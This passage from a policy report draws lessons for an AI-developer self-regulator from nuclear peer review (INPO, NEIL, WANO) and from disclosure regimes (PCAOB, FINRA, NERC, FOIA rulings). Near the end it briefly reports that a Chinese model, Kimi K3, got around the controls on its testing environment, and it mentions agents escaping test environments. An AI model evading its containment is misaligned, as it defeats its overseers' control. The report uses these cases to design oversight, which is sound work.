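Insurance is the pressure closest to a legal requirement. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required operators to carry insurance for cleaning up their own sites, currently at least $1.06 billion per site. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities it covers, provides this insurance. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) reports the rating agency AM Best's finding that NEIL underwrites essentially all property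 insurance for US nuclear utilities. An operator that NEIL turned away would struggle to meet a condition of its licence.

NEIL uses this position to obtain INPO's findings. As a condition of insurance, it required Philadelphia Electric to have INPO send NEIL every evaluation report on the utility's reactors, and the utility told INPO to do so in November 1984. NEIL could therefore learn what INPO's inspectors thought of Peach Bottom more than two years before the NRC closed the plant. Pate's 1988 letter does not mention any action by NEIL against the utility in that time, so the insurer may have exerted little pressure over Peach Bottom.

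Members of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) also have money at stake in one another's plants. NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014) for the South Texas Project, a plant with two reactors, set a premium of $4,785,000 for the year. It also allowed NEIL, a mutual insurer, to collect a "retrospective premium adjustment" of $47,850,000, ten times the premium, if claims exceeded its funds. The Texas owners could therefore have to pay for a serious accident at another member's plant.

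INPO also runs the industry's system for accrediting training. A separate board reviews each plant's programmes for operators and technicians, and can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. The threat of losing accreditation matters because the NRC accepts it as evidence that a programme meets the NRC's training rule. Without it, the plant would have to show compliance some other way.

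Accreditation didn't prevent the trouble at Peach Bottom. In December 1983 INPO warned every nuclear utility about a series of errors in moving control rods, which regulate a reactor's power. Peach Bottom's training coordinator put INPO's follow-up report on the operators' monthly reading list, but the operations engineer took it off. In March 1986 the plant's operators made a control rod error. None of the four people involved had taken the accredited course for new operators, although all had passed tests on control rods within the previous year. INPO's reviewer concluded that training hadn't been a major factor.

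### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

INPO's warnings began with its December 1984 evaluation, in which the team reported a "pervasive unwillingness" among managers and supervisors to confront poor work. Plant managers believed that headquarters would overrule them if they tried. A year later, INPO gave the plant its rating of 5.

Philadelphia Electric's managers came to the exit meeting in January 1986 ready to challenge individual findings. They won four or five of the arguments, and the discussion kept returning to those. A week later, Pate wrote to Everett that Everett's organization was using its knowledge "to defend the status quo". He added that even if INPO dropped a fifth of its 431 items, Peach Bottom would still have many more than most plants. Everett replied that Pate had misread the response, which he had meant to help INPO improve its inspections, and promised not to rest until INPO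 rated the plant among the best.

When the evaluators returned in April, they saw the senior engineer who advised the shift kick an operator behind the knee while the operator was at the controls of a running reactor. The operator's legs buckled, and neither supervisor in charge spoke to the engineer about it. In June the regulator, the NRC, proposed a $200,000 penalty for a string of operator errors and wrote to Everett about the operators' complacency. Its chairman met privately with Everett in November to express concern.

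INPO raised the rating to 4 after its October evaluation. Its inspectors had seen some improvement but still criticized the supervision of operators. A 4 meant that the plant "generally" met the industry's high standards, yet within months the NRC learned that operators were sleeping in the control room.

Six engineers from General Electric exposed the problem. Philadelphia Electric had hired them in late 1986 to make the control room more professional, and the operators resented them. The engineers told the company's management what they saw, and when nothing improved they told the NRC, which ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987. Operators can easily behave well while inspectors are visiting, and it took people who worked every shift to see how they behaved the rest of the time.

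At Everett's request, INPO formed a panel of four executives from well-run utilities and one of Pate's staff to advise on the recovery. The company sent the NRC a recovery plan in August without properly reviewing it with the panel. The plan mostly blamed the plant and required operators to undergo psychological assessment. Pate thought the operators could reasonably ask why their managers needed none. On 28 August he told a committee of the company's board that headquarters hadn't fundamentally changed and that any improvements probably wouldn't last.

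The plan didn't persuade the NRC either. At a public meeting in September, its chairman, Lando Zech, told the executives that they had serious management problems and that he needed to see results. A spokesman called the rebuke "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). In October the NRC's staff suspended their review until the company produced a better plan.

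That autumn INPO again rated Peach Bottom a 5. At the exit meeting, in front of almost all his senior nuclear managers, Everett in effect asked why INPO was telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganized. In December the company refused to let INPO read its internal investigation. Pate insisted that a safety organization had a right to the facts, and the company let one INPO manager see the file at company headquarters. The file held about seven inches of interview records and, according to a company lawyer, no written analysis. Witnesses described one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep and another when only one person was there while the reactors were running. Others described video games and rubber band fights.

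On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote to the chairman of the board's committee and asked that every director receive a copy. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", but blamed headquarters for it and noted that nobody there appeared to have lost a job. He recommended bringing in more than one senior manager from outside. In separate correspondence, INPO asked the company to send the letter to NEIL, to the plant's co-owners and to the NRC's chairman. Austin did so, adding a covering note that said the letter raised "no new substantive issues".

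Austin soon left, which the company called a retirement and the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert called a resignation. On 7 March the company announced that Everett would retire in April but stay on the board and chair its executive committee. Paquette, a former Philadelphia Electric executive who had spent two years at another utility, took over from both men (Paquette, 1988). The new head of the nuclear business, Corbin McNeill, had run reactors at two other companies and commanded a nuclear submarine. The company revised its plan in April, partly to follow INPO's recommendations, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). The plant didn't run again until 1989.

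INPO's letter was not the only pressure on the board to remove the two executives, who were both on their way out within two months of it. Pate had told a committee of the board much the same thing in August, and the NRC had already rejected the company's plan. The company put the cost of the shutdown at $58 million for 1987, or about $210,000 for every day the order was in force that year, which was more than the entire $200,000 penalty of 1986. The directors probably acted because they believed the plant would stay closed under the existing managers, and INPO's letter gave them strong reason to believe it.

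INPO had identified the central problem by January 1985, but this made little difference for more than two years. INPO sent its warnings mainly to the people it was criticizing, the reactors were still earning money, and a rating of 5 carried no penalty. Rees emphasizes how much INPO depends on the regulator behind it. NRC staff saw the value of this connection, and in March 1988 they asked for any information that the company gave INPO about the restart.

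### Davis-Besse, 2002

INPO's visits to Davis-Besse, a plant near Toledo, Ohio, failed to uncover corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. Cooling water contains boric acid, and water leaking from the nozzle had eaten through about six inches of steel over several years. The reactor's pressure was held back only by a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick, which was not designed for that purpose.

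The corrosion had left visible signs. Rust clogged the filters on the plant's radiation monitors so quickly that staff had to change them every day or two. Inspectors had photographed rust-coloured deposits on the lid in 2000, and managers had repeatedly postponed a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect. INPO had been evaluating the plant throughout, as had the NRC, whose inspectors worked there full time. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant for inspection by the end of the year, but then let the plant run until February. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have identified or prevented the corrosion.

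INPO can take a problem to a board or an insurer only if its inspectors find it. At Davis-Besse, the inspectors relied partly on what the plant's staff recorded and pursued, and in 2006 the plant's operator admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information about past inspections. INPO responded by publishing principles for a strong safety culture in 2004 and building them into its evaluations. The plant stayed closed for two years, and repairs and replacement power cost its owner roughly $600 million.

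### Better results with several causes

American nuclear plants run far better than they did when INPO began. According to the Energy Information Administration, the average reactor produced 56 percent of its maximum output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000, and the figure has been above 90 percent in most years since. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, which happen when a safety system detects a fault, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one a year in the early 1990s. A typical reactor now goes a year without any.

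Every US operator joined INPO at about the same time, so there is no group of similar plants outside it for comparison. Several other things changed over the same period:

- The NRC imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, including better control rooms and training, and began grading plants' management.
- About 40 reactors started up in the 1980s. New reactors tend to shut down unexpectedly more often, so the rate would have fallen as they matured.
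- About a dozen reactors closed between 1989 and 1998, many of them old, small or unreliable, which raised the average of those that remained.
- Operators refuelled less often and learned to do it faster. This raises output without necessarily making a plant safer.
- Many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and large specialist companies bought reactors from local utilities. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that these two changes were associated with a 10 percent improvement in operating performance.

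INPO can most plausibly take credit for the fall in automatic reactor shutdowns. Most of the fall came in the 1980s, before plants faced competition, while INPO was setting targets for shutdowns and circulating the lessons of each event. But the NRC was also pressing for fewer shutdowns, and nobody has separated the two effects. Output is a poor measure of safety, because the Davis-Besse plant kept generating power while its reactor lid corroded.

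### What a body of AI developers could copy

AI developers could adopt INPO's inspection methods without a new law. Evaluators could sit with the staff who monitor a model in use and see whether anyone answers the alerts. They could also follow a safety team's warning through the company to see whether anyone with authority acted on it. Tests of a model wouldn't reveal unanswered alerts or ignored warnings. Peer evaluators would be harder to arrange than in the nuclear industry, because a visiting engineer from a rival could learn information worth billions of dollars. Retired staff or specialists from security firms would be safer, though they might know less about the newest systems.

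A body like SAFA could also copy INPO's private ratings, but they would probably work less well. With about 50 plants to compare, a utility's chief executive could see that his was among the worst. A rating would mean much less among only five developers, and each of their chief executives would have a commercial reason to leak a rival's rating.

Letters to directors are the easiest measure to copy, because each signatory to the Accord agreed to set up an independent board committee that could receive them. An AI body could send each evaluation to that committee from the first year. INPO did not take its case against Philadelphia Electric's managers to a board committee until after the NRC had closed the plant. A letter has less force where the chief executive controls the board. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so its directors couldn't remove him against his will.

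The case of the General Electric engineers suggests that employees and contractors could also be given, without a law, a confidential way to report directly to the body. Staff see how a developer behaves between inspections, and their managers may ignore their concerns.

Insurance could put pressure on AI developers only if a law or an NRC-style rule required them to buy cover and the insurer then demanded evaluations, as NEIL did. Developers could set up a mutual insurer now, but nothing would oblige them to buy from it. NEIL has power over nuclear operators because the NRC requires cover that only NEIL sells. Accreditation would need less government action. SAFA's founders already plan to certify auditors, and CAISI could give the certificate some weight by accepting only certified auditors' work, although CAISI's own tests are voluntary.

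The most important missing piece is a regulator that can stop a developer and say what it must do to resume. The government took Anthropic's models offline in June, so it has some power to stop a developer. But Anthropic got its models back by negotiation, and no inspector had to certify that anything inside the company had changed. By contrast, the NRC's order required Philadelphia Electric to submit a detailed plan for approval, and NRC staff wouldn't finish reviewing the plan until the company had linked each of its failings to a cause and a correction.

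## International peer review by WANO after Chernobyl

INPO's members all worked in one country, under one regulator. After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986, nuclear plant operators tried a similar approach across Cold War rivals. On 15 May 1989 they met in Moscow to sign the charter of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms* reported that nearly all of the 150 organizations running nuclear plants, in 31 countries, came to sign. Lord Marshall, the head of Britain's state electricity generator and WANO's first chairman, told them it was sad "that we have needed accidents to persuade us of the necessity of it".

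### Why operators did not wait for a treaty

Within five months of Chernobyl, governments had agreed on two treaties, which commit states to report accidents that could spread radiation across borders and to help one another respond. They did not adopt a treaty on the safety of the plants themselves, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, until 1994. It provides for no inspections. Each government reports on its own plants, and the others review the reports at periodic meetings. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had inspectors with treaty powers, but their job was to check that countries weren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Safety inspectors who could order changes would have overridden national regulators, which few governments wanted.

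The operators could move sooner because they asked much less of one another. They wanted to exchange information faster, share a database and put the staff of different plants in direct contact, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989). They also wanted to improve the industry's public image. None of this required a government to give up authority, although the Soviet state-owned operators could hardly have joined without their government's consent. Western utilities could probably best make Soviet plants safer by working with the people who ran them.

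### How the centres and reviews work

WANO has regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, and a coordinating office in London. Each operator belongs to at least one centre. In the structure that WANO's chairman, Laurent Stricker, described in 2012, every region had its own chairman and places on the governing board, so Moscow had the same standing as Atlanta. WANO's president at the time was Vladimir Asmolov of Rosenergoatom, which runs Russia's nuclear plants.

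A WANO peer review resembles an INPO evaluation, including the confidential report, but the experts can come from plants in other countries. WANO dates its first review to 1992, at the Paks plant in Hungary, which has Soviet-designed reactors. WANO had members on both sides of the Cold War, but its formal reviews began only after the Soviet Union had dissolved, so they are weaker evidence for cooperation between active rivals than they might seem.

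Some later reviews took place during ongoing international disputes. WANO reviewed Iran's Bushehr plant in 2011, while Iran was under United Nations sanctions over its nuclear programme. The trade journalist Dalrymple, who interviewed WANO's leaders in 2013, reported that WANO had carried out 500 reviews since 1992.

The IAEA offers a similar service, the Operational Safety Review Team mission, which a government has to request. The IAEA assembles an international team, judges the plant against its published standards and normally makes the report public. It has run a little over 200 of these missions since 1982. WANO reaches more plants because its members have to host reviews, whether or not their governments ask for them.

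In 2012 WANO and the IAEA agreed to exchange reviewers, coordinate their schedules and share some information about incidents. They still give outsiders little detail about a new plant. Under WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews Guideline* (2025), the host's chief executive is to receive an independent assessment of whether the plant is ready to start, while other WANO members and IAEA states receive generic information about areas for improvement.

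### Fukushima and the reforms

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. The following month Stricker said the industry had been overconfident. He said WANO had applied the lessons of earlier disasters to how plants were run, but not yet to their design (*Nuclear safety chief calls for reform*, Physics Today, 2011).

WANO's managing director was just as direct that August in *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate, 2011), which asked whether WANO had failed and gave some of the evidence. WANO aimed to review each station every six years, but 21 stations had gone longer without a review, some for 10 to 13 years. Reviewers kept finding weaknesses that earlier teams had already reported. About 30 reactors sent WANO no reports of mishaps. Of the most important events in 2010, 62 percent were directly related to lessons that WANO or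 others had already circulated. Reviews were too rare, and many operators could evidently ignore them.

WANO's official position was softer. That October, it said the accident "was not a failure of WANO", though it had exposed gaps in emergency preparedness, accident management, fuel storage and, to some extent, design. World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO* reported that members meeting in Shenzhen, China, had unanimously approved a reform package. Fourteen senior executives, including Americans, Russians, Ukrainians, Chinese and Japanese, had drawn it up.

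| Subject | Position in 2011 | Position by 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Station reviews | Every six years, with some long delays | Every four years, with a follow-up after two |
| Company headquarters | No required review | Review every six years; every member had hosted at least one |
| Grades | No common grade | A confidential number comparing the plant with the rest of the world's |
| Emergencies and spent fuel | Gaps in coverage | Part of station reviews |
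| Plant design | Largely outside the reviews | Reviewers check how the operator manages safety features, but don't evaluate the design |

The 2018 column follows WANO's account in the Nuclear Plant Journal (2018), so it is the organization's assessment of its own reforms. Some of the change is easy to confirm. WANO had 170 staff in 2011 and expected nearly 400 by 2014. It needed more staff because moving from a six-year to a four-year cycle means 50% more full reviews each year, not counting follow-up visits. To reduce the load, WANO began to count reviews by comparable bodies such as INPO, if they passed its checks.

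The four-year cycle is harder to confirm. WANO now writes that it "has moved towards" that frequency, which is more cautious than the 2018 account. WANO's reviews are confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how many stations are overdue. In 2012, Asmolov called on WANO to publish its peer reviews. Jacques Régaldo, who succeeded Stricker as chairman, refused, telling Dalrymple that people speak differently when they know their words will become public. He was also unwilling to share the results of WANO's review of its own offices.

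The design reform fell furthest short of what was needed. The tsunami was higher than the plant's designers had allowed for, and under the 2018 rules a WANO team still wouldn't judge whether the designers had assumed a high enough wave. That is the national regulator's job, and Japan's regulator had failed.

WANO did much better at spreading a warning. Six days after the tsunami, it asked every member to check whether its plants could cope with an extreme event and reply by 13 May. By August it had replies covering every commercial reactor in the world outside the two Fukushima sites. The most common gap, reported 218 times, was emergency equipment that might not survive an earthquake. Few government bodies could have surveyed the plants of some 30 countries in that time. Operators assessed their own plants, but WANO could check their answers at the next review.

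### When an operator ignores WANO

Membership is voluntary, but members must host reviews, correct problems promptly, share reports of mishaps, and provide money and staff. If a chief executive doesn't meet these obligations, WANO's board or a team of other chief executives talks to him directly, according to Régaldo (2013) in *WANO actions to reinforce the Operators Safety Culture worldwide*. Régaldo mentioned no fine or public notice, and WANO can't close a plant. INPO has the same limits, but it can rely on a strong regulator and on an insurer that its members need. WANO doesn't have that support in every country where it works.

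Talking to a chief executive is also useless if he doesn't know about the problem. In February 2012, during refuelling, the Kori 1 reactor in South Korea lost all its main electrical power for 12 minutes and its cooling for 19. The station manager hid this from the regulator and from his own headquarters (Felgate 2012, *Post-Fukushima WANO*). In a staff survey that the IAEA later reported, only 23 percent answered positively when asked whether safety was the plant's overriding priority. A year later Régaldo told Dalrymple that no reactor was "silent" any longer. He meant that every reactor had reported something, but operators could still have withheld other problems.

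Russia's invasion of Ukraine tested WANO more severely. In early March 2022, Russian forces seized Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear plant. Ukraine's plants had belonged to WANO's Moscow centre since the organization's founding, and their operator, Energoatom, asked to leave. On 31 March, WANO's board moved Energoatom and all its plants to the Paris centre, according to Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). The closed Chornobyl plant, whose accident had led to WANO's creation, moved to the Paris centre in July.

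Another industry body, the EUR Association, which writes common requirements for reactor designs, had suspended Rosenergoatom on 17 March, according to Energoatom. WANO kept it as a member, and the Russian state news agency TASS later reported that Rosenergoatom's chief executive had attended WANO's general meeting in Abu Dhabi. Rosenergoatom's continued membership preserves a channel to the people who run Russia's reactors, but it also shows how little WANO could do about a member's part in a military occupation. WANO's loose structure allowed it to survive a war between its members' countries, but the occupied Zaporizhzhia plant needed observers who could report in public. The IAEA, acting for governments, stationed staff there and issues regular public statements about the plant's condition.

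### Could rival AI developers review one another?

WANO's reviewers could help foreign plants without helping a competitor. An American utility that taught a Hungarian plant to maintain its pumps better lost no customers, because the two sold power in different countries. AI reviewers would lack this advantage, because American and Chinese developers compete for the same customers all over the world.

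Military secrecy would be a bigger obstacle. Companies had long sold civilian reactors abroad, and states kept their most sensitive nuclear work in separate weapons programmes. The separation was imperfect, since the Chernobyl type of reactor descended from Soviet plutonium producers and Soviet authorities had hidden its flaws from its operators. A frontier AI model, by contrast, can be both a commercial product and a cyberweapon. In September China's state security minister wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A Chinese reviewer who studied Mythos's safeguards would also learn their weaknesses, so the US government would surely forbid the visit.

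WANO gave Moscow equal standing from the start, and China is asking for something similar. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* reports that in June China called for a global AI organization open to every country, instead of one led by the United States. Hassabis describes the American body he proposes as a starting point for international standards, but *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) argues that Beijing wants an equal role in setting them.

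No leading Chinese developer is known to have accepted Hassabis's plan. Tang Jie, who founded the developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers, and he released his latest model openly, TechCentral reports. China's government relies on state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, and it is drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents. A Chinese developer would therefore probably need its government's approval to join any international review, as Soviet operators presumably did. In a Reuters report carried by The Standard, Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety group Concordia AI, said Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over how to frame and rank them.

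Foreign institutes can test open-weight models without an invitation, which makes part of the job easier. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, had got around the controls on its testing environment. But such tests can't show how a company treats its models before release, such as whether it isolates agents during training, which is the kind of working practice WANO's reviewers look at.

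The most realistic version of a WANO for AI would start with sharing information, as WANO did three years before its first peer review. Developers in rival states could exchange reports of agents that escaped their test environments, with the technical details removed. Visits could come later and cover only containment and emergency procedures, so that reviewers never saw a model's parameters or its training methods. Regional centres would let Chinese companies work mainly with reviewers their government trusted. WANO's experience suggests that these reviews should still include foreign experts, though. After Fukushima, it promised to have international experts at every review, which implies that some earlier teams had lacked them. A Chinese centre that reviewed only Chinese companies would do little to reassure anyone else.

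### The Paris call

The closest thing to an international agreement among AI developers is the Paris call for AI safety and security, which President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the Canadian government's list of signatories, which has six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia).

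WANO's founders included nearly every nuclear operator in the world. Two of the leading American developers have signed the Paris call, but Google, Meta and all Chinese companies have not. Several of its ten companies, such as Synthesia, which makes video avatars, are not frontier developers. Neither the United States nor China has signed, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attended the meeting.

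The signatories promised more openness than WANO's members did. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), they will publish the non-sensitive results of model evaluations in a public repository, in a standard format, and strengthen warnings about serious incidents. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers, which might have exposed an episode like Kori's sooner.

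The call relies partly on an existing network of government AI institutes and creates no review teams of its own to carry this out. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French announcement set no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had no objection to the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. WANO's record only partly supports him. Its members changed their practices without an international regulator, but they had a permanent staff visiting them, and most also answered to a national regulator that could close a plant.

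Some governments want an institution closer to the IAEA. In September, 20 countries asked UN members to explore creating a body that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed capability thresholds. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that President Trump told the General Assembly on the same day that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. American and Chinese support therefore looks unlikely for now, and without it the body would have no right to visit most frontier developers.

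Access to markets may offer a way around that refusal. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, along with EU members, open their combined markets only to models that pass pre-release testing and independent audits. Tom Wheeler, a former US communications regulator, credits the success of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, and the Basel committee on banking to real penalties for non-compliance. Three of the Paris signatories already belong to a market with such penalties, the EU. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models sold there, including those from Google and Meta, whether or not their developers signed anything in Paris.

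## Confidential and public findings

WANO's chairman had a good reason for refusing to publish reviews. Inspectors depend on staff to admit mistakes, and a company that expects press coverage has a reason to coach its staff or stop recording problems. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from acting on the findings. Peach Bottom's investors, for example, couldn't use INPO's worst rating to press for new managers in the 14 months before the NRC closed the plant.

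### What each body publishes

INPO keeps its plant evaluations within the industry. It circulates reports on significant mishaps to the whole industry and the NRC, but not to the public.

FINRA publishes its disciplinary decisions and names the firms and brokers involved. It also runs BrokerCheck, a free website where customers can look up a broker's past jobs, penalties and customer complaints, although brokers can sometimes get complaints deleted. Its routine examination reports stay private, but once a year it describes the most common problems its examiners found, without naming the firms, so other firms can still learn most of the lessons.

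The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of public companies, divides each inspection report into two parts. Part I describes faults in particular audits, and the board publishes it at once without naming the audited companies. Part II criticizes the firm's quality controls, such as how it trains and supervises its auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act keeps Part II secret at first. According to the PCAOB's *Remediation*, the firm has twelve months to address the criticisms to the board's satisfaction, and the board publishes any that the firm hasn't addressed by then.

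This makes publicity a penalty that a firm can avoid by improving. Under the PCAOB's *Staff Guidance Concerning the Remediation Process*, the firm needs to make only "substantial, good faith progress", so a criticism can stay secret permanently even if part of the weakness remains. The board also needs time to judge the firm's efforts after the twelve months end. It finished its report on Deloitte in May 2008 but did not publish the criticisms of Deloitte's quality controls until October 2011.

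The Act also keeps the PCAOB's disciplinary cases confidential until they are settled or final, as Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* notes. An audit firm can therefore protect its reputation for years by contesting a case. FINRA's complaints become public when it files them, so a brokerage gains much less from delay.

### *Critical Mass* and voluntary reports

INPO's reports on mishaps could stay confidential only if the NRC also withheld its copies. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records, but Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information. The NRC had received the reports since 1982 under an agreement with INPO, according to *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*, a 1991 appeals court ruling by the D.C. Circuit. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear campaign, asked the NRC for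 copies. The NRC refused, and the campaign sued.

Under a test the court adopted in 1974, information was confidential if releasing it would probably make such information harder for the government to get or substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The campaign had a strong argument under this test because the NRC conceded that it could order its licensees to hand over the reports, so it would not lose access if INPO stopped volunteering them.

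In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the full D.C. Circuit ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. The court kept the old test of confidentiality for information that the government requires, and created an easier one for information that a company supplies voluntarily. Such information is confidential if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public. INPO didn't publish its event reports, so they were exempt from disclosure.

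The campaign warned that agencies and industries could now avoid disclosure by agreeing on voluntary reporting. It alleged that the NRC had done this by dropping a plan for much wider mandatory reporting once INPO offered to run a voluntary system. The majority replied that FOIA doesn't require an agency to use its powers in whatever way makes the most information public.

Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the court, wrote in dissent that releasing the reports would serve FOIA's central purpose by showing how well the NRC was doing its job. She also cited an earlier case about silicone breast implants, in which a judge had applied the old test and refused to let the Food and Drug Administration withhold animal studies and complaint surveys that a company had volunteered. Under the new test the agency would probably have won, because companies don't customarily publish evidence against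 their own products.

The courts never fully examined INPO's main practical claim, that plant staff would be less candid if the reports became public. In 1991 a three-judge panel asked for testimony from ordinary plant employees, but the full court set aside the panel's ruling and adopted a new test that made the testimony unnecessary. According to the Justice Department, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1993.

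The Supreme Court went further in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), rejecting the requirement to show competitive harm even for information that the government compels. Commercial information is now confidential if its owner actually keeps it private, at least when the government has promised to do the same. The distinction between voluntary and required reports therefore matters much less than it did in 1992. A 2016 amendment makes withholding slightly harder, because an agency must now reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects.

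An AI developer that gives CAISI its internal test results, or an audit by a body like SAFA, can expect CAISI to withhold them from FOIA requesters, which should make developers more willing to share. SAFA's own files would be even harder to obtain, because FOIA covers federal agencies and SAFA would be a private body. Protection from FOIA doesn't stop a congressional subpoena, and Congress can require publication by statute.

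Ginsburg's example is the more worrying one for AI. Developers are least likely to publish results showing that their models are dangerous, which are the results customers most need to know. The campaign's complaint could also recur if officials accept SAFA's reports and see no need for their own reporting rule. A law that creates an AI regulator should therefore specify what the regulator must publish, since FOIA requests will yield very little.

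### The utilities without names

NERC names the utilities that break its operating standards. RTO Insider's *Notice of Penalty (NOP)*, for example, lists a $1.25 million settlement with Entergy, whose staff had allegedly ignored several high-priority warnings, one of which led to a loss of power for some customers. NERC used to withhold names for breaches of cybersecurity standards, publishing edited notices that called the company an "unidentified registered entity". This policy was meant to encourage utilities to report themselves and to avoid showing attackers which ones were weak, according to *Major utilities sanctioned for cybersecurity violations* (2019), a briefing by the law firm Willkie.

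This policy covered the $10 million penalty of January 2019, the largest NERC had ever imposed. NERC's 765-page file described a "lack of management engagement, support, and accountability" but didn't name the company. A week later, *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security* (Sobczak and Behr, 2019) identified it from industry sources as Duke Energy, which serves more than 7 million customers. Duke declined to comment. The worry about attackers was reasonable, because Duke was still overhauling its security when its name came out. So was the worry about self-reporting, because Duke had reported most of the violations itself, according to CIO Dive.

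NERC also withheld a company's name after the security lapse was over. Pacific Gas & Electric left sensitive grid schematics on the public internet for ten weeks in 2016, until a friendly hacker alerted it, and paid a $2.7 million penalty in 2018. By then the name would not have helped an attacker, but customers and state regulators could have used it to ask the company what had changed.

Public Citizen's *FERC Should Require Naming the Utility Facing a Record Penalty* called for disclosure in the Duke case. Michael Mabee, who campaigns for better grid security, used FOIA requests to uncover names from older cases. His *Duke Redux* reports that Duke paid a $5,000 fine in 2010 for breaking the same standards that it broke again before 2019. The standards cover broad duties and Duke is a group of companies, so the later breaches may have had different causes. But nobody outside the regulators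 could ask whether the causes were the same while both notices were anonymous.

FERC said that it had received an unprecedented number of FOIA requests about these cases since 2018. In August 2019 its staff and NERC's proposed adding a public cover letter to each notice with the company's name, the standards it had broken and the penalty, while keeping the technical details secret. The proposal drew 77 sets of comments. In September 2020 the staffs instead recommended publishing nothing about cybersecurity penalties, not even the edited notices. Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen told Utility Dive that this was "a complete 180".

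FERC adopted the stricter policy. By March 2024 it had released 141 names from the older cases and refused to release 1,349, according to Mabee's *FOIA Lawsuit and CIP Violation Database*. Mabee sued over the refusals in 2019 and was still seeking summary judgment about five years later, according to *Plaintiff's Notice of Fifth Declaration of Michael Mabee* (Mabee, 2025). The secrecy now covers the cybersecurity breaches that make up most of NERC's caseload.

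FERC could have protected weak utilities by naming them only after NERC had confirmed the repairs. It could also test the claim that naming discourages self-reporting. NERC does name utilities that breach operating standards, so FERC could compare how often utilities report those breaches with how often they report breaches of cybersecurity standards.

### Does publicity change behaviour?

Studies of auditors suggest that clients react to a published finding only when it reveals something about the audit firm as a whole. In 2010 Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman compared the PCAOB's early inspection reports with the peer reviews they replaced. Audit firms' market shares had changed in response to the peer reviews but not to the PCAOB's reports, which contained no overall verdict and from which the PCAOB withheld its criticisms of quality controls. Albert Nagy found in 2014 that firms lost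 market share after the PCAOB published those criticisms.

Losing business doesn't necessarily lead a firm to improve its work. In December 2007 the PCAOB publicly censured Deloitte and fined it $1 million over a single audit. Jeff Boone, Inder Khurana and K. K. Raman found that over the next three years Deloitte did worse than its main rivals at keeping and winning clients, but they detected no improvement in its audits.

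The best evidence that publicity improves safety comes from workplaces. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration began to issue press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a set amount. In a 2020 study, Matthew Johnson compared the effects of penalties just above and just below that amount, because those cases should otherwise have been similar. After a press release, nearby workplaces in the same industry broke fewer rules and had fewer injuries. He estimated that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement as one press release.

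Published scores can also distort behaviour. When New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery in the 1990s, David Dranove and colleagues found that surgeons and hospitals shifted toward healthier patients and that sicker patients fared worse. If customers judged AI developers by their published pass rates, developers would have a similar reason to choose easy tests, so the self-regulator should choose the tests.

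### Disclosure rules for an AI self-regulator

Different findings need different rules, because a hidden test question and a break-in at a hospital have little in common. The rules might look like this:

| Type of information | Supervising agency receives it | Public receives it |
|---|---|---|
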